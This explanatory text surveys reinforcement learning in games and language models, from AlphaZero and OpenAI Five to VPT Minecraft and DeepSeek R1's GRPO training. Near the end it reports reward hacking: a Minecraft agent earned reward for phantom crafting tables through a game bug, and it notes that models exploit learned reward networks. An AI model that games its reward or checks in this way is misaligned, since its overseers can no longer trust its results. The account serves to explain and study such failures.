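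Chess programs had long relied on alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and passes the value of the best line, rather than an average, back to the root. Silver and colleagues set AlphaZero against Stockfish, a champion alpha-beta program that examined 60 million positions a second to AlphaZero's 60,000. In an earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), they suggested that averaging might suit a neural network better because the errors in its estimates partly cancel, whereas a search for the best line tends to pick out the largest error and carry it to the root. Choosing the highest of several inexact estimates also causes overestimation in DQN.

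### How the search trains the network

In the example, the search turned probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 into visit shares of about 0.09 and 0.91. AlphaZero uses these shares as the training target for the network's move probabilities, and the result of the game as the target for its value. With $\pi(a)$ for the share of visits to each move, $p(a)$ for the network's probability, $v$ for its predicted result and $z$ for the actual one (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), gradient descent reduces

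$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. If the network predicted 0.1 and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.81. The second is 1.48 with the old probabilities, and would fall to 0.30 if the network matched the search exactly.

The network thus learns to give immediately the answer that took the search 800 simulations. The next search starts from these better probabilities and values, so it can look further along the good lines and produce a better target again. The search also gives the agent a suggested answer for every position, which reinforcement learning normally lacks. A policy gradient would have only the result of the game to learn from. The suggested answer may be wrong, because the search can only be as good as the values it averages. Training on the results of finished games ties those values to winning.

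### What training took and what it achieved

Silver and colleagues used nearly all of their hardware to generate games, with 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs (chips designed for neural networks) playing and 16 second-generation TPUs training the network. At 800 simulations per move, a 100-move game needs up to 80,000 network evaluations. They updated the network 700,000 times each for chess, shogi and Go, in batches of 4,096 positions. The 2017 and 2018 versions of the work differ most in Go, where the later training run took far longer.

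| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games, 2017 version | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time, 2017 version | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Training time, 2018 version | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Opponent to overtake | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo (2016) |
| Time to overtake it, 2018 version | 4 hours | 2 hours | 30 hours |
| Final match, 2018 version | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses against Stockfish | 91.2% of games won against Elmo | 61% of games won against AlphaGo Zero |

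AlphaZero's first chess match against Stockfish, in 2017, had only 100 games and a fixed minute per move. The later match was a better test of Stockfish because it had 1,000 games and gave each program three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move, to divide as it liked. AlphaZero also won further matches against a newer Stockfish and against one with a strong library of openings, and it still beat Stockfish when given a tenth of the thinking time. The Go result is less conclusive because AlphaZero played a version of AlphaGo Zero that had made 700,000 training updates, compared with 3.1 million for the 40-day version.

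### Going round in circles

An agent can keep beating its previous version without getting better. Suppose an agent learning rock-paper-scissors by self-play always plays rock. Training moves it to the best reply, paper, then to scissors, which beats paper, and then back to rock, which beats scissors. Each version beats the one before it in every game, but the fourth is the same as the first. All of these changes would pass AlphaGo Zero's test, which requires a new player to win more than 55 percent of games against the previous one.

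Forgetting makes the problem worse. Once the agent stops playing a strategy, its copy stops playing it too, so training no longer includes any examples of how to counter it. Updates for other situations change the same weights, and can gradually weaken the agent's ability to counter the old strategy. This decline won't show up in the agent's results against itself.

Chess and Go are less prone to this than rock-paper-scissors, because both players see the whole board and a perfect player would never need to act unpredictably. Even so, researchers have built opponents that beat strong Go programs. The danger is greater in games with hidden information, where a predictable player is easy to exploit. AlphaZero's search also can't be applied directly to these games, because it starts from the exact position, which the players can't see.

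An old remedy is to train an agent against its earlier strategies as well as its current one. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each new strategy is the best reply to the average of all earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, that average approaches a third for each option, and no reply can beat that mix on average.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind applied this idea on a large scale in AlphaStar, its 2019 program for StarCraft II. In this war game, players build armies in real time and see only the parts of the map near their own units. AlphaStar began by imitating human games, then trained in a league, a growing pool of current agents and frozen earlier versions. The league had three kinds of member: main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*).

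The main agents were the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played against themselves, old copies from the league and the exploiters, and they more often met opponents they tended to lose to. A main exploiter trained only to beat the current main agents. It could rely on a crude surprise attack that any prepared player would stop, since its purpose was to make the main agents learn to stop such attacks. A league exploiter looked for weaknesses that the whole pool shared.

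In rock-paper-scissors, such a pool would soon contain frozen copies that play rock, paper and scissors. An agent that switched to paper would beat the rock copies but lose to the scissors copies, so it would gain nothing by cycling through the moves again. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top rank on StarCraft II's public ladder. The drawback of a league is that much of the computing goes into agents that serve only as opponents for others to learn to beat.

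### Generals.io without a league

Straka and colleagues tested whether an agent could do without all this in Generals.io, a simpler online war game. Two players each start with a base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells, and a player wins by capturing the other's general. Armies grow with the territory a player holds. Players see only their own cells and the ones next to them, plus a scoreboard with each side's total army and land. Both players move at the same time, every half second.

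The agent learned with PPO and played only against its current self. It received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no other reward. It did not copy human games or use search. Its network has about 15 million weights. Its inputs include a memory of what the agent has seen, such as the position of the enemy general, and the opponent's last 512 scoreboard totals.

The first obstacle was that an untrained agent plays at random and hardly ever captures a general on a full-size map, where the generals start at least 17 steps apart. Even playing against a copy of itself gives it almost no wins to learn from. So the researchers started with the generals 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance in stages, up to 28. The agent moved to the next stage once it won 60 percent of its games against an opponent that moved at random. The researchers didn't change the reward, but they still helped the agent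 find its first wins.

Two additions made training more effective. The software updated the network only on the quarter of moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative. Many of the other moves came from games that were already decided, so the network could learn little from them, and skipping them halved the time for each round of training. The agent that played in public also used a running average of the weights over roughly the last thousand rounds instead of the latest weights. Averaging may protect against forgetting, with little extra computation, by preserving answers to strategies that the current agent no longer meets, though the researchers offer this only as an intuition. In direct games, the averaged weights were on average 65 Elo points stronger than the latest weights, which corresponds to an expected score of about 59 percent.

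Training took seven days on four H200 graphics processors. Judging from the reported batch sizes and game lengths, the agent played something like 50 million games, about as many as AlphaZero played in chess. But each move took much less computation, because the agent needed one pass through a small network where AlphaZero needed hundreds of passes. The game's simulator is also fast, running more than 40 million turns a second on one processor.

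An earlier Generals.io agent, built by some of the same researchers, used human games, shaping rewards and a population of three agents. Without shaping, it learned an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. In a new comparison with smaller networks, agents trained with potential-based shaping were 150 Elo points ahead of those trained without it after one day, but only about 90 ahead after two. Shaping therefore seems to have sped up training in this game without being essential. There was no such comparison for the league. Generals.io evidently doesn't require a league, but one trained on the same budget might still have produced a stronger agent, and the result may not carry over to StarCraft II, which is a much larger game.

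The agent played on the public ladder from April to June 2026 without further training. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5 percent. Against people rated 100 or higher, the strongest group, it won 110 games and lost 48. Straka and colleagues also recalculated everyone's ratings from all 173,776 ranked games played in those months. The agent came first under every setting they tried, but under the setting that gave the most weight to recent games, they estimated a 25 percent chance that another player was at least as good.

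The researchers call the agent superhuman because of these results and its record against the two highest-rated players, counting games up to 20 September. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, by 189 games to 67, a margin unlikely to be due to luck. It also beat shimatetsu by 32 to 18, but this is weaker evidence that it is the better player. At the end of the two months that score was 25 to 17, and an equal player would do at least that well about 14 percent of the time. The agent then won seven of eight later games, which lowered that probability to 3 percent.

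## How many repetitions training takes

The Generals.io agent played about 50 million games to become stronger than the best human players. Other well-known agents also needed far more practice than a person gets. An agent is sample-efficient if it needs little experience to reach a given level, and the table below shows how widely agents differ in sample efficiency. It includes two agents for team games, one for the shooter Quake III Arena and OpenAI Five for the battle game Dota 2. The 2026 entry is MeanQ-BBF, an Atari agent that Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox designed to learn from very little play (*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, 2026).

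| Agent | Experience | Time at normal speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015), per game | 200 million frames | 38 days | Beat a human tester in 23 of 49 Atari games |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017), three-day run | 4.9 million games | about 560 years | Beat the AlphaGo that defeated Lee Sedol |
| Quake agents (2018) | about 450,000 games | about 4 years | Beat strong human players |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | roughly 500 million games | about 45,000 years | Beat the Dota 2 world champions |
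| MeanQ-BBF (2026), per game | 400,000 frames | about 2 hours | Roughly human level over 26 Atari games |

The number of Quake games comes from Turney's *AI learns multi-player video game*. The Go figure is based on an assumed hour per game, and the Dota figure on an assumed 45 minutes. The table can't be used to rank the agents because the tasks are too different. For example, two hours of practice makes much more difference in a simple Atari game than in Dota.

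### Capture the flag in Quake

In capture the flag, two teams try to steal each other's flag, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. DeepMind's agents saw only the screen and the game's points, and each game used a new, randomly generated map. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues found that an agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing.

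The researchers therefore used the training process to set the shaping rewards. Each of 30 agents had its own set of numbers for converting game points, such as those for capturing a flag, into rewards. Each agent learned from its own rewards through reinforcement learning. Meanwhile, the software replaced agents that won too rarely with altered copies of better ones, and the alterations included the reward numbers. As a result, reward schemes that led to wins spread through the population. The software also tended to match agents of similar skill, because an agent learns little from a game whose winner is predictable.

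On maps that neither side had seen, two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than two human players. Two professional games testers then practised against a fixed pair of agents for twelve hours, and still won only 25 percent of their games. Some of the agents' advantage came from faster reactions and better aim. They reacted to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people, and hit 80 percent of their shots, compared with 48 percent. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents won less often but still did better than people.

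### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a much longer game. Two teams of five players try to destroy a building in each other's base, and each player controls one character, called a hero. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each hero's controller makes about 20,000 decisions in that time. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that an average of 8,000 to 80,000 actions are available at each moment, depending on the hero.

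Five copies of one network with 159 million weights controlled the team. Each copy received nearly the same information, plus an input that identified its hero. The network received the game state as about 16,000 numbers instead of images, because drawing the screen for every training game would have multiplied the computation needed. People wrote fixed rules for buying items and choosing which abilities to improve. The agent could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

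The developers wrote the shaping rewards at the start of the project, based on their own knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later. These are some of them:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Losing one's own hero | −1 | That hero |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | That hero |
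| Each unit of experience gained | 0.002 | That hero |

Every reward except the one for winning shrank by 40 percent every ten minutes of the game. The reward for a barracks started out larger than the reward for winning, but after 40 minutes it was only about 0.8. Heroes earn much more gold and experience late in a game, so without this correction training would have concentrated on the last part. The software also subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's, so any gain for one team was a loss for the other.

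Another setting, called team spirit, determined how far teammates shared their rewards. If hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$, the team's average is $\bar\rho$ and team spirit is $\tau$, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

Suppose one hero earns a reward of 1 and its four teammates earn nothing. With team spirit at 0, that hero keeps the whole reward. At 0.5 it receives 0.6 and each teammate receives 0.1, and at 1 all five receive 0.2. The developers ultimately wanted full sharing, because only the team's result matters. But a lower setting worked better early on, when each hero still had to learn which of its own actions were useful.

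Shaping rewards mostly reduced the amount of experience the agent needed. In a smaller test, an agent rewarded only for winning learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, but took much longer than one with shaping rewards. The developers also had to change its discount factor. The normal factor reduced a reward three minutes away to 37 percent of its size and a reward half an hour away to less than a hundredth of a percent, so a win would have had little effect on what the agent learned about early moves. For the win-only agent, they raised the factor until a reward half an hour away kept about 60 percent of its size.

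OpenAI Five learned with PPO, playing 80 percent of its games against its current self and the rest against older versions. It trained for 180 days between June 2018 and April 2019. OpenAI (2019) reported that OpenAI Five had played about 10,000 years of Dota by August 2018, when it lost to professionals at The International, the game's main tournament. It had played about 45,000 years by the following April, when it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none on the 13th.

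OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games, though 3,140 of those wins came when opponents quit. Without the abandoned games, it still won 99 percent. The 42 losses were to 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once.

Developing the agent while it learned added to the amount of training. The game's makers released new versions, and the agent's developers kept adding inputs and actions, so the developers modified the trained network more than twenty times instead of starting again. Afterwards they trained a new agent from random weights with the final setup. It needed two months and about a fifth of the computing used for the original agent, and it won more than 98 percent of its games against the original.

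### Why agents need so much experience

Training takes many repetitions partly because results are noisy. Suppose a new habit raises an agent's chance of winning from 50 to 51 percent. Telling this gain from luck with reasonable confidence would take about 20,000 games with the habit and 20,000 without it. A gain of ten percentage points would take only about 200 of each. The agent also has to learn about many habits from the same games, and a Dota game contains about 20,000 decisions but has only one winner. Shaping rewards and a good critic reduce the noise, so the agent needs much less experience.

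Learning rules are also designed to change the network slowly. PPO, for example, removes the incentive to make an action more likely once its probability has risen by about 20 percent on one batch of data. At that rate, an action with a probability of 1 percent needs about 22 batches to reach 50 percent, even if every batch favours it.

Much of the experience is also repetitive, since consecutive screens are nearly identical. And an agent that starts from random weights knows nothing about the world. A person who sees a key and a locked door in Montezuma's Revenge can guess what to do, while the agent has to discover through rewards that the key matters.

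### Simulators, parallel games and stored experience

Developers usually get this much experience by running many copies of a game at once, and each copy can run slowly. The Dota games ran at about half their normal speed so that each machine could run slightly more than twice as many. Playing 250 years of Dota a day at that speed takes roughly 180,000 simultaneous games. Running the games, choosing actions and updating the network each took about 30 percent of Berner and colleagues' computing budget.

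Running more games in parallel saves time but can require more play in total. In early training, batches eight times as large let the Dota agent reach the same skill sooner, with 2.5 times fewer updates, but it used about 3.2 times as many steps of play.

Running parallel copies helps much less when a game needs a lot of computing power. In *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026) trained a goalkeeper inside the football game EA SPORTS FC 25, where five copies on one machine produced only about 120 decisions a second. Training took up to four days, but the game could change daily, so the developers wanted a new agent every morning. The researchers made more updates per decision, added experience recorded earlier and started training from selected match situations. These changes cut training to about 12 hours. The new goalkeeper's save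 rate was 10 percent higher than the hand-written goalkeeper's.

Stored experience is easy to reuse, but not every learning rule can benefit from it. DQN, which is based on Q-learning, used each stored step about eight times. The Dota developers trained their agent with PPO, which, unlike Q-learning, depends on fresh data. When they used each step two or three times, training took twice as long, and using each step eight times could prevent the agent from learning to play competently. Data only a few minutes old also slowed training.

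### Two hours of Atari

The Atari 100k test measures what an agent can learn from 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the agent sees 400,000 frames per game, or just under two hours of play. This is 1/500 of what DQN used. The test leaves out games that demand advanced exploration or memory, so a good score doesn't mean an agent could learn Montezuma's Revenge in two hours.

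Researchers convert the scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is human level. They often report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. Otherwise a few games that are easy for agents, such as Breakout and Boxing, would dominate the average.

In 2021, EfficientZero became the first agent to pass human level on the median game, at 109 percent. It combined tree search with a learned model of the game. EfficientZero V2 improved on this in 2024. In between, BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") did slightly better than human level on the interquartile mean without a model of the game. BBF has a much larger network than DQN and, in its best setting, makes eight updates per action, while DQN makes one update every four actions. So much training on so little data can make the network memorise its experience, so BBF periodically resets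 some of its weights.

Feigenbaum and colleagues tried to improve BBF in two ways, using two updates per action throughout to save computing:

| Agent | Weights | Score | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| BBF with a wider network | 210 million | 0.72 | 14 times as much |
| MeanQ-BBF | 195 million | 0.96 | 8 times as much |

A wider network made the agent worse, probably because it overfitted. MeanQ-BBF instead trains five BBF networks and averages their Q-values. If their errors were independent, the average would have less than half the typical error of a single network. Averaging also reduces overestimation. MeanQ-BBF beat BBF in 15 of the 26 games, a modest improvement that took eight times as much computing, and it still scores lower than BBF does in BBF's best setting.

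Changing how the agent explores takes less computation. In *Counteractive RL* (Korkmaz, 2026), agents take the action with the lowest Q-value when they would normally take a random one. Early in training, Q-values are mostly noise, so this action is no worse than a random one, but the network's estimate for it tends to be further off and the agent learns more from correcting it. Korkmaz reports a 248 percent improvement over the baseline on Atari 100k, but that baseline was weak and the result only roughly matched agents that learn a model of the game.

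### Practising inside a world model

A world model is a network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. An agent with a good one can practise on predictions and play the real game much less. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, works in three stages that repeat throughout training:

1. The agent plays the real game and stores what happens.
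2. The world model trains on the stored sequences. It compresses each screen into a short list of numbers and learns to predict the next list, the reward and whether the episode will end.
3. Starting from stored situations, the world model generates imagined sequences of 15 steps. An actor and a critic train on these as if they were real play.

From 1,000 stored situations, the agent gets 15,000 steps of practice while the real game stands still. The sequences are short because errors build up. If the model had a 95 percent chance of predicting each step correctly, all 15 steps would be right only 46 percent of the time. (An agent can also learn to exploit a model's mistakes.)

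DreamerV3 was the first agent to learn to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human recordings or a planned series of easier tasks. Minecraft generates a new world for each game, and the player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, smelt the iron and dig deep underground. The agent received a reward the first time it obtained each of 12 items in an episode, ending with the diamond. These rewards guided it towards the diamond, but it still had to learn how to get each item. The researchers also made blocks break faster, because an agent whose actions are partly random rarely holds a button down long enough to break a block at the normal speed.

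DreamerV3 trained for 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at Minecraft's normal speed, to learn a task that takes a proficient player around 20 minutes. World models therefore don't make every task quick to learn. Results on Atari 100k are also uneven. *NASDAQ* (2026) compares DreamerV3's scores with those of the Q-learning agent it introduces. DreamerV3 earned 20,300 points in Battle Zone, four times as many as the Q-learning agent, but it scored 10 in Breakout, compared with that agent's 17, and 0 in Freeway, a game about crossing a road. An agent can't learn about a reward from its world model if that reward never appears in its experience.

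### Learning rules found by machine

People designed all the learning rules described so far. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to discover one. Their method, DiscoRL, uses a "teacher" network that takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and outputs targets for the agent's network to train on. The software then calculates how changing the teacher's weights would have affected the agent's later rewards, and adjusts those weights by gradient descent. After this search, the teacher stays fixed, and new agents can use it to learn other games. The discovered rule did better than existing hand-designed rules on the standard Atari games and also worked well on games not used in the search.

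The search takes a great deal of experience. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, notes that one version needed about 34 billion steps across 57 Atari games. A later version, trained on 103 games, used 2,048 of Google's TPU chip cores for 60 hours. The search may still be worthwhile if many people reuse the rule, because they only have to train their own agents.

Gaspard, an independent researcher, tested whether random neural networks could replace the human-designed games. He generated artificial games in which one random network determined what happened after each action and two others set the reward, and chose 16 in which an agent could learn something useful. After 225 million steps of training on these, the teacher taught better than it had with its initial random weights in all 26 games he tested, including six that people had designed. DQN still did better on most of them. In Lunar Lander,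 where the player lands a spacecraft, agents averaged 47 points with GREMLIN's rule and 188 with DQN. Results also varied a lot between runs. In Space Invaders, three agents scored over 270 and two scored below 35. Gaspard ran only one search, so it is hard to know whether a larger one would find a rule that matches DQN.

### Counting actions in unfamiliar games

Atari 100k gives an agent two hours to practise a game. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, instead tests how quickly an agent works out a game it has never seen. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. *Schema* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 25 public games, 55 for official tests and 55 for a competition.

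If a reasonably good first-time human player needs $h$ actions to complete a level and the agent needs $a$, the level's score is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 115 percent. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 percent. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, gives the example of a level that takes a person 10 actions and the agent 100, for a score of 1 percent. This makes trial and error very expensive. Random play takes 2,046 actions on average to get through a chain of ten two-way choices. Against a person who needed ten, that is worth about 0.002 percent.

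Agents that learn during play have scored low so far. In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026), Onoda, Kawano and colleagues started with a fixed program that searches a game systematically, and it scored 0.15 on the public games. They then added a world model that trained on every action during play, and the search program favoured actions whose predicted results looked new. This raised the score to 0.46, but the agent scored only 0.20 on the competition's hidden games. The scores are probably percentages, since *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a competition score of 16.53 for another system.

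Other agents rely on large language models. Several of these agents write and repair a game's rules as program code. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested coding agents based on the language models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the 25 public games. Each agent began every game with an empty workspace, so it couldn't use notes from earlier games.

ARC-AGI-3 scores count only the actions taken in the new game, not the text and other data on which a language model trained or a person's years of experience with objects, goals and other games. Onoda and colleagues measured how much earlier training helped their world model, which had learned from recordings of people playing other ARC-AGI-3 games. They tested how well it predicted the cells that a game's rules were about to change. The full model, which also learned during play, got 69 percent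 of these cells right. An identical network that started from random weights and learned only during play got 35 percent, and the pretrained network without further learning got 18 percent.

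## Starting from a pretrained model instead of random actions

Onoda and colleagues' world model predicted unfamiliar games better because it had first trained on recordings of people playing other games. Developers can give a policy a similar head start by training it to imitate people before it acts and learns from reward. AlphaGo and AlphaStar began this way, and so do today's language models.

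The main benefit of starting from a pretrained model is that the agent earns its first reward sooner. On a chain of 20 two-way choices, an agent acting at random gets all 20 right about once in a million attempts. An agent that has learned from people to choose correctly 90 percent of the time gets all 20 right in 12 percent of its attempts, so training has successes to reinforce from the start. The drawback is that the agent rarely tries actions that people rarely take. If a better route requires three consecutive actions, each of which people take one time in a hundred, the imitating agent finds it once in a million attempts, while an agent choosing at random between two actions at each step finds it once in eight.

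### Learning Minecraft from videos

Imitation requires examples that pair each situation with the action the player took. People have posted a huge amount of Minecraft video online, but the videos don't show which keys the players pressed. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to fill in the missing actions.

The researchers paid people to play while software recorded every keypress and mouse movement, which produced 1,962 hours of labelled play. They used it to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that takes a stretch of video and infers the action at each frame. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the network also has the frames that follow. If the inventory opens on the next frame, the player must have pressed the inventory key. The network inferred 90.6 percent of keypresses correctly on recordings it hadn't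 trained on. Later tests suggested that about 100 hours of labelled play would have been enough.

The researchers then collected about 270,000 hours of online video and filtered out unsuitable parts, such as segments with the player's face in a corner. The inverse dynamics model labelled the remaining 70,000 hours. A second network, with half a billion weights, was trained to predict these labels using only the current and earlier frames. Its loss was minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the labelled action. This kind of imitation is called behavioural cloning.

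The network also learned to copy people's pauses. Players press nothing in 35 percent of frames, but early versions of the imitating network were often idle more than 95 percent of the time. Removing idle frames from the training data reduced the problem.

The finished network chopped down trees, turned the logs into planks and sometimes built a crafting table, the workbench that most tools require. It made 0.19 tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the hired players. Still, random actions would hardly ever produce a single log. The agent acts 20 times a second through the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, and breaking off a log takes 60 attack actions in a row. An agent that attacked at random half the time would do this about once in a billion billion attempts.

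### What reinforcement learning added

Baker and colleagues then gave the agent ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, though skilled players usually need more than twenty. The agent earned a reward for each item on the way. It got 1 point for a crafting table, 4 for an iron pickaxe and 8 for a diamond pickaxe. Items that players gather in bulk were worth less per item, so the first eight logs earned an eighth of a point each. The agent learned with a variant of PPO over about 1.4 million episodes, or 27 years of play at normal speed.

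The researchers compared several starting points, including the general video model and an "early-game" version trained further on videos of people starting a new world.

| Starting point | Average reward | What the agent learned to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost 0 | Occasional sticks, but no reliable supply of logs |
| General video model | About 13 | Items up to iron ore and furnaces |
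| Early-game model | About 25 | Every item, including a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| Early-game model, no penalty for leaving the imitated policy | Lower; progress stalled early | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80 percent of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20 percent. People given the same task managed these in 57 and 15 percent, though they made the diamond pickaxe more often, in 12 percent. The agent also used efficient digging patterns and burned old wooden pickaxes as fuel. Each result comes from a single training run, but the gaps between the starting points are large enough that luck probably doesn't explain them. (DreamerV3 later learned to find diamonds from random weights, though in an easier version of the game.)

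The penalty mattered because the agent could lose a skill before that skill had earned anything. The video model had seen people smelt iron, so it may have had some tendency to do the same once it had ore and a furnace. But early in training the agent had neither, and updates that improved its woodcutting changed the same weights. Baker and colleagues therefore penalised the agent for moving away from the imitated policy, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

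$$\text{KL} = \sum_a \pi_{\text{pre}}(a)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{pre}}(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{pre}}$ is the frozen imitated policy and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained. Suppose there are two actions and the imitated policy takes one of them 10 percent of the time. If training halves that to 5 percent, the divergence is 0.02. If training cuts it to 0.1 percent, the divergence is 0.37. The penalty is therefore small for moderate changes but large when the agent nearly abandons an action that people take. It replaced the entropy bonus, so an agent with no reason to prefer one action acted like a person instead of at random.

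A constant penalty would also have kept the agent close to human habits, so the researchers multiplied the penalty's weight by 0.9995 after every round of training. Over about 4,000 rounds, this reduced the weight from 0.2 to about 0.03.

A starting model that plays better doesn't always lead to a better agent. Baker and colleagues also trained a version of the video model on recordings of people building houses, and it made far more crafting tables than the early-game model. In a preliminary comparison of reinforcement learning from each model, the agent that started from the house-building model was ahead at first, but the one that started from the early-game model overtook it after 800,000 episodes.

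### Crafting reward without crafting

The agent that started from the general video model also found a fault in the reward, which Dharna and colleagues describe. If a player clicks on an item in Minecraft's recipe book and closes the inventory before the game has filled the crafting grid, a phantom copy of the item appears in the inventory. The player spends no materials on it and can't use it. The game doesn't count the item as crafted, but the reward code counted it as obtained.

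The agent learned to collect the reward for a crafting table in this way. Without a real table, it couldn't make a wooden pickaxe or earn the rewards that depend on one. Unlike circling in the boat race, this strategy earned the agent less reward than the intended one. A phantom table earns 1 point, while making or gathering everything up to the iron pickaxe in the rewarded quantities earns 24. But an agent that has never reached the later items has no experience of earning the full 24.

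The early-game model didn't lead to the same behaviour. The researchers suggest that it had a stronger habit of crafting properly because its videos showed many people making their first tables and tools, so its agent reached later items often enough for the phantom table to lower its return. This is plausible but remains a hypothesis. The accounts also disagree about how much harm the exploit did. Dharna and colleagues report that it probably kept the agent from learning even the steps needed for a pickaxe, but in the 2022 paper the agent mines iron ore, which requires a stone pickaxe.

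### Language models and answers a program can check

A language model is a network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that people wrote. It can serve as a policy without changing its design, because it already gives a probability for every possible next token. Its early attempts at a maths problem are sometimes correct, so reinforcement learning has successes to reinforce.

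The Chinese company DeepSeek applied this to its model DeepSeek-V3 Base. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe the result, a model called R1-Zero. The terms from games carry over as follows:

- An action is the choice of the next token, and the observation is the question plus everything the model has written so far.
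- An episode is one complete answer, including the written reasoning before it. The limit was 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later.
- The reward comes at the end. For maths, a program compares the final answer with the known one. For code, it runs the submitted program on a set of tests.

DeepSeek gave its model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, according to *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* in Science News. It also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places, but not for how it reasoned. Guo and colleagues avoided using a trained network to score the reasoning tasks, because they had found that models learn to exploit such networks in long training runs.

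### A baseline from a group of answers

When PPO trains a language model, the critic is usually another large network, which is expensive to train. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with one another. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

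where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group.

If one answer in a group of four is correct and there is no reward for format, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.58. The update makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely, and PPO's clipping limits the change. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so a mistake that the model corrected on the way to the right answer also becomes more likely. Over many groups, steps that don't affect the result should appear about equally often in correct and incorrect answers.

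Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If three of the four answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of only 0.58. DeepSeek used groups of 16, in which a single correct answer gets 3.87. But if all the answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that answers a question correctly 5 percent of the time produces at least one correct answer in 56 percent of groups of 16. If it succeeds 0.1 percent of the time, only 1.6 percent of groups contain one. The pretrained model therefore determines which questions are useful for training at the start.

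### What R1-Zero gained without worked examples

Developers usually train a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues skipped this step for R1-Zero because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. R1-Zero still started from a model trained on human text, so it began with far more ability than a random network. Over 10,400 training steps, it produced 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers to some 208,000 questions.

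The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised this to 86.7 percent. The answers also became much longer. The model increasingly checked its results and tried alternative approaches, and its use of the word "wait" in such passages rose suddenly at one point in training. The reward didn't directly favour any of these changes, but it didn't penalise length, and longer answers with more checking were evidently correct more often.

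R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The developers therefore trained the released model, R1, on several thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style, followed by more reinforcement learning. The first version trained on these examples followed instructions much better, but its AIME score fell to 59.0 percent. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of examples. Further training raised the final model's score to 79.8 percent, but R1-Zero still scored higher on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, with 88.1 percent to R1's 78.8. This fits the suspicion that human examples can limit a model's performance, although R1 was also trained for other goals, such as helpfulness and keeping to one language.

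A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called R1 "quite influential" in work on reinforcement learning for language models during 2025.

### New solutions or more frequent ones

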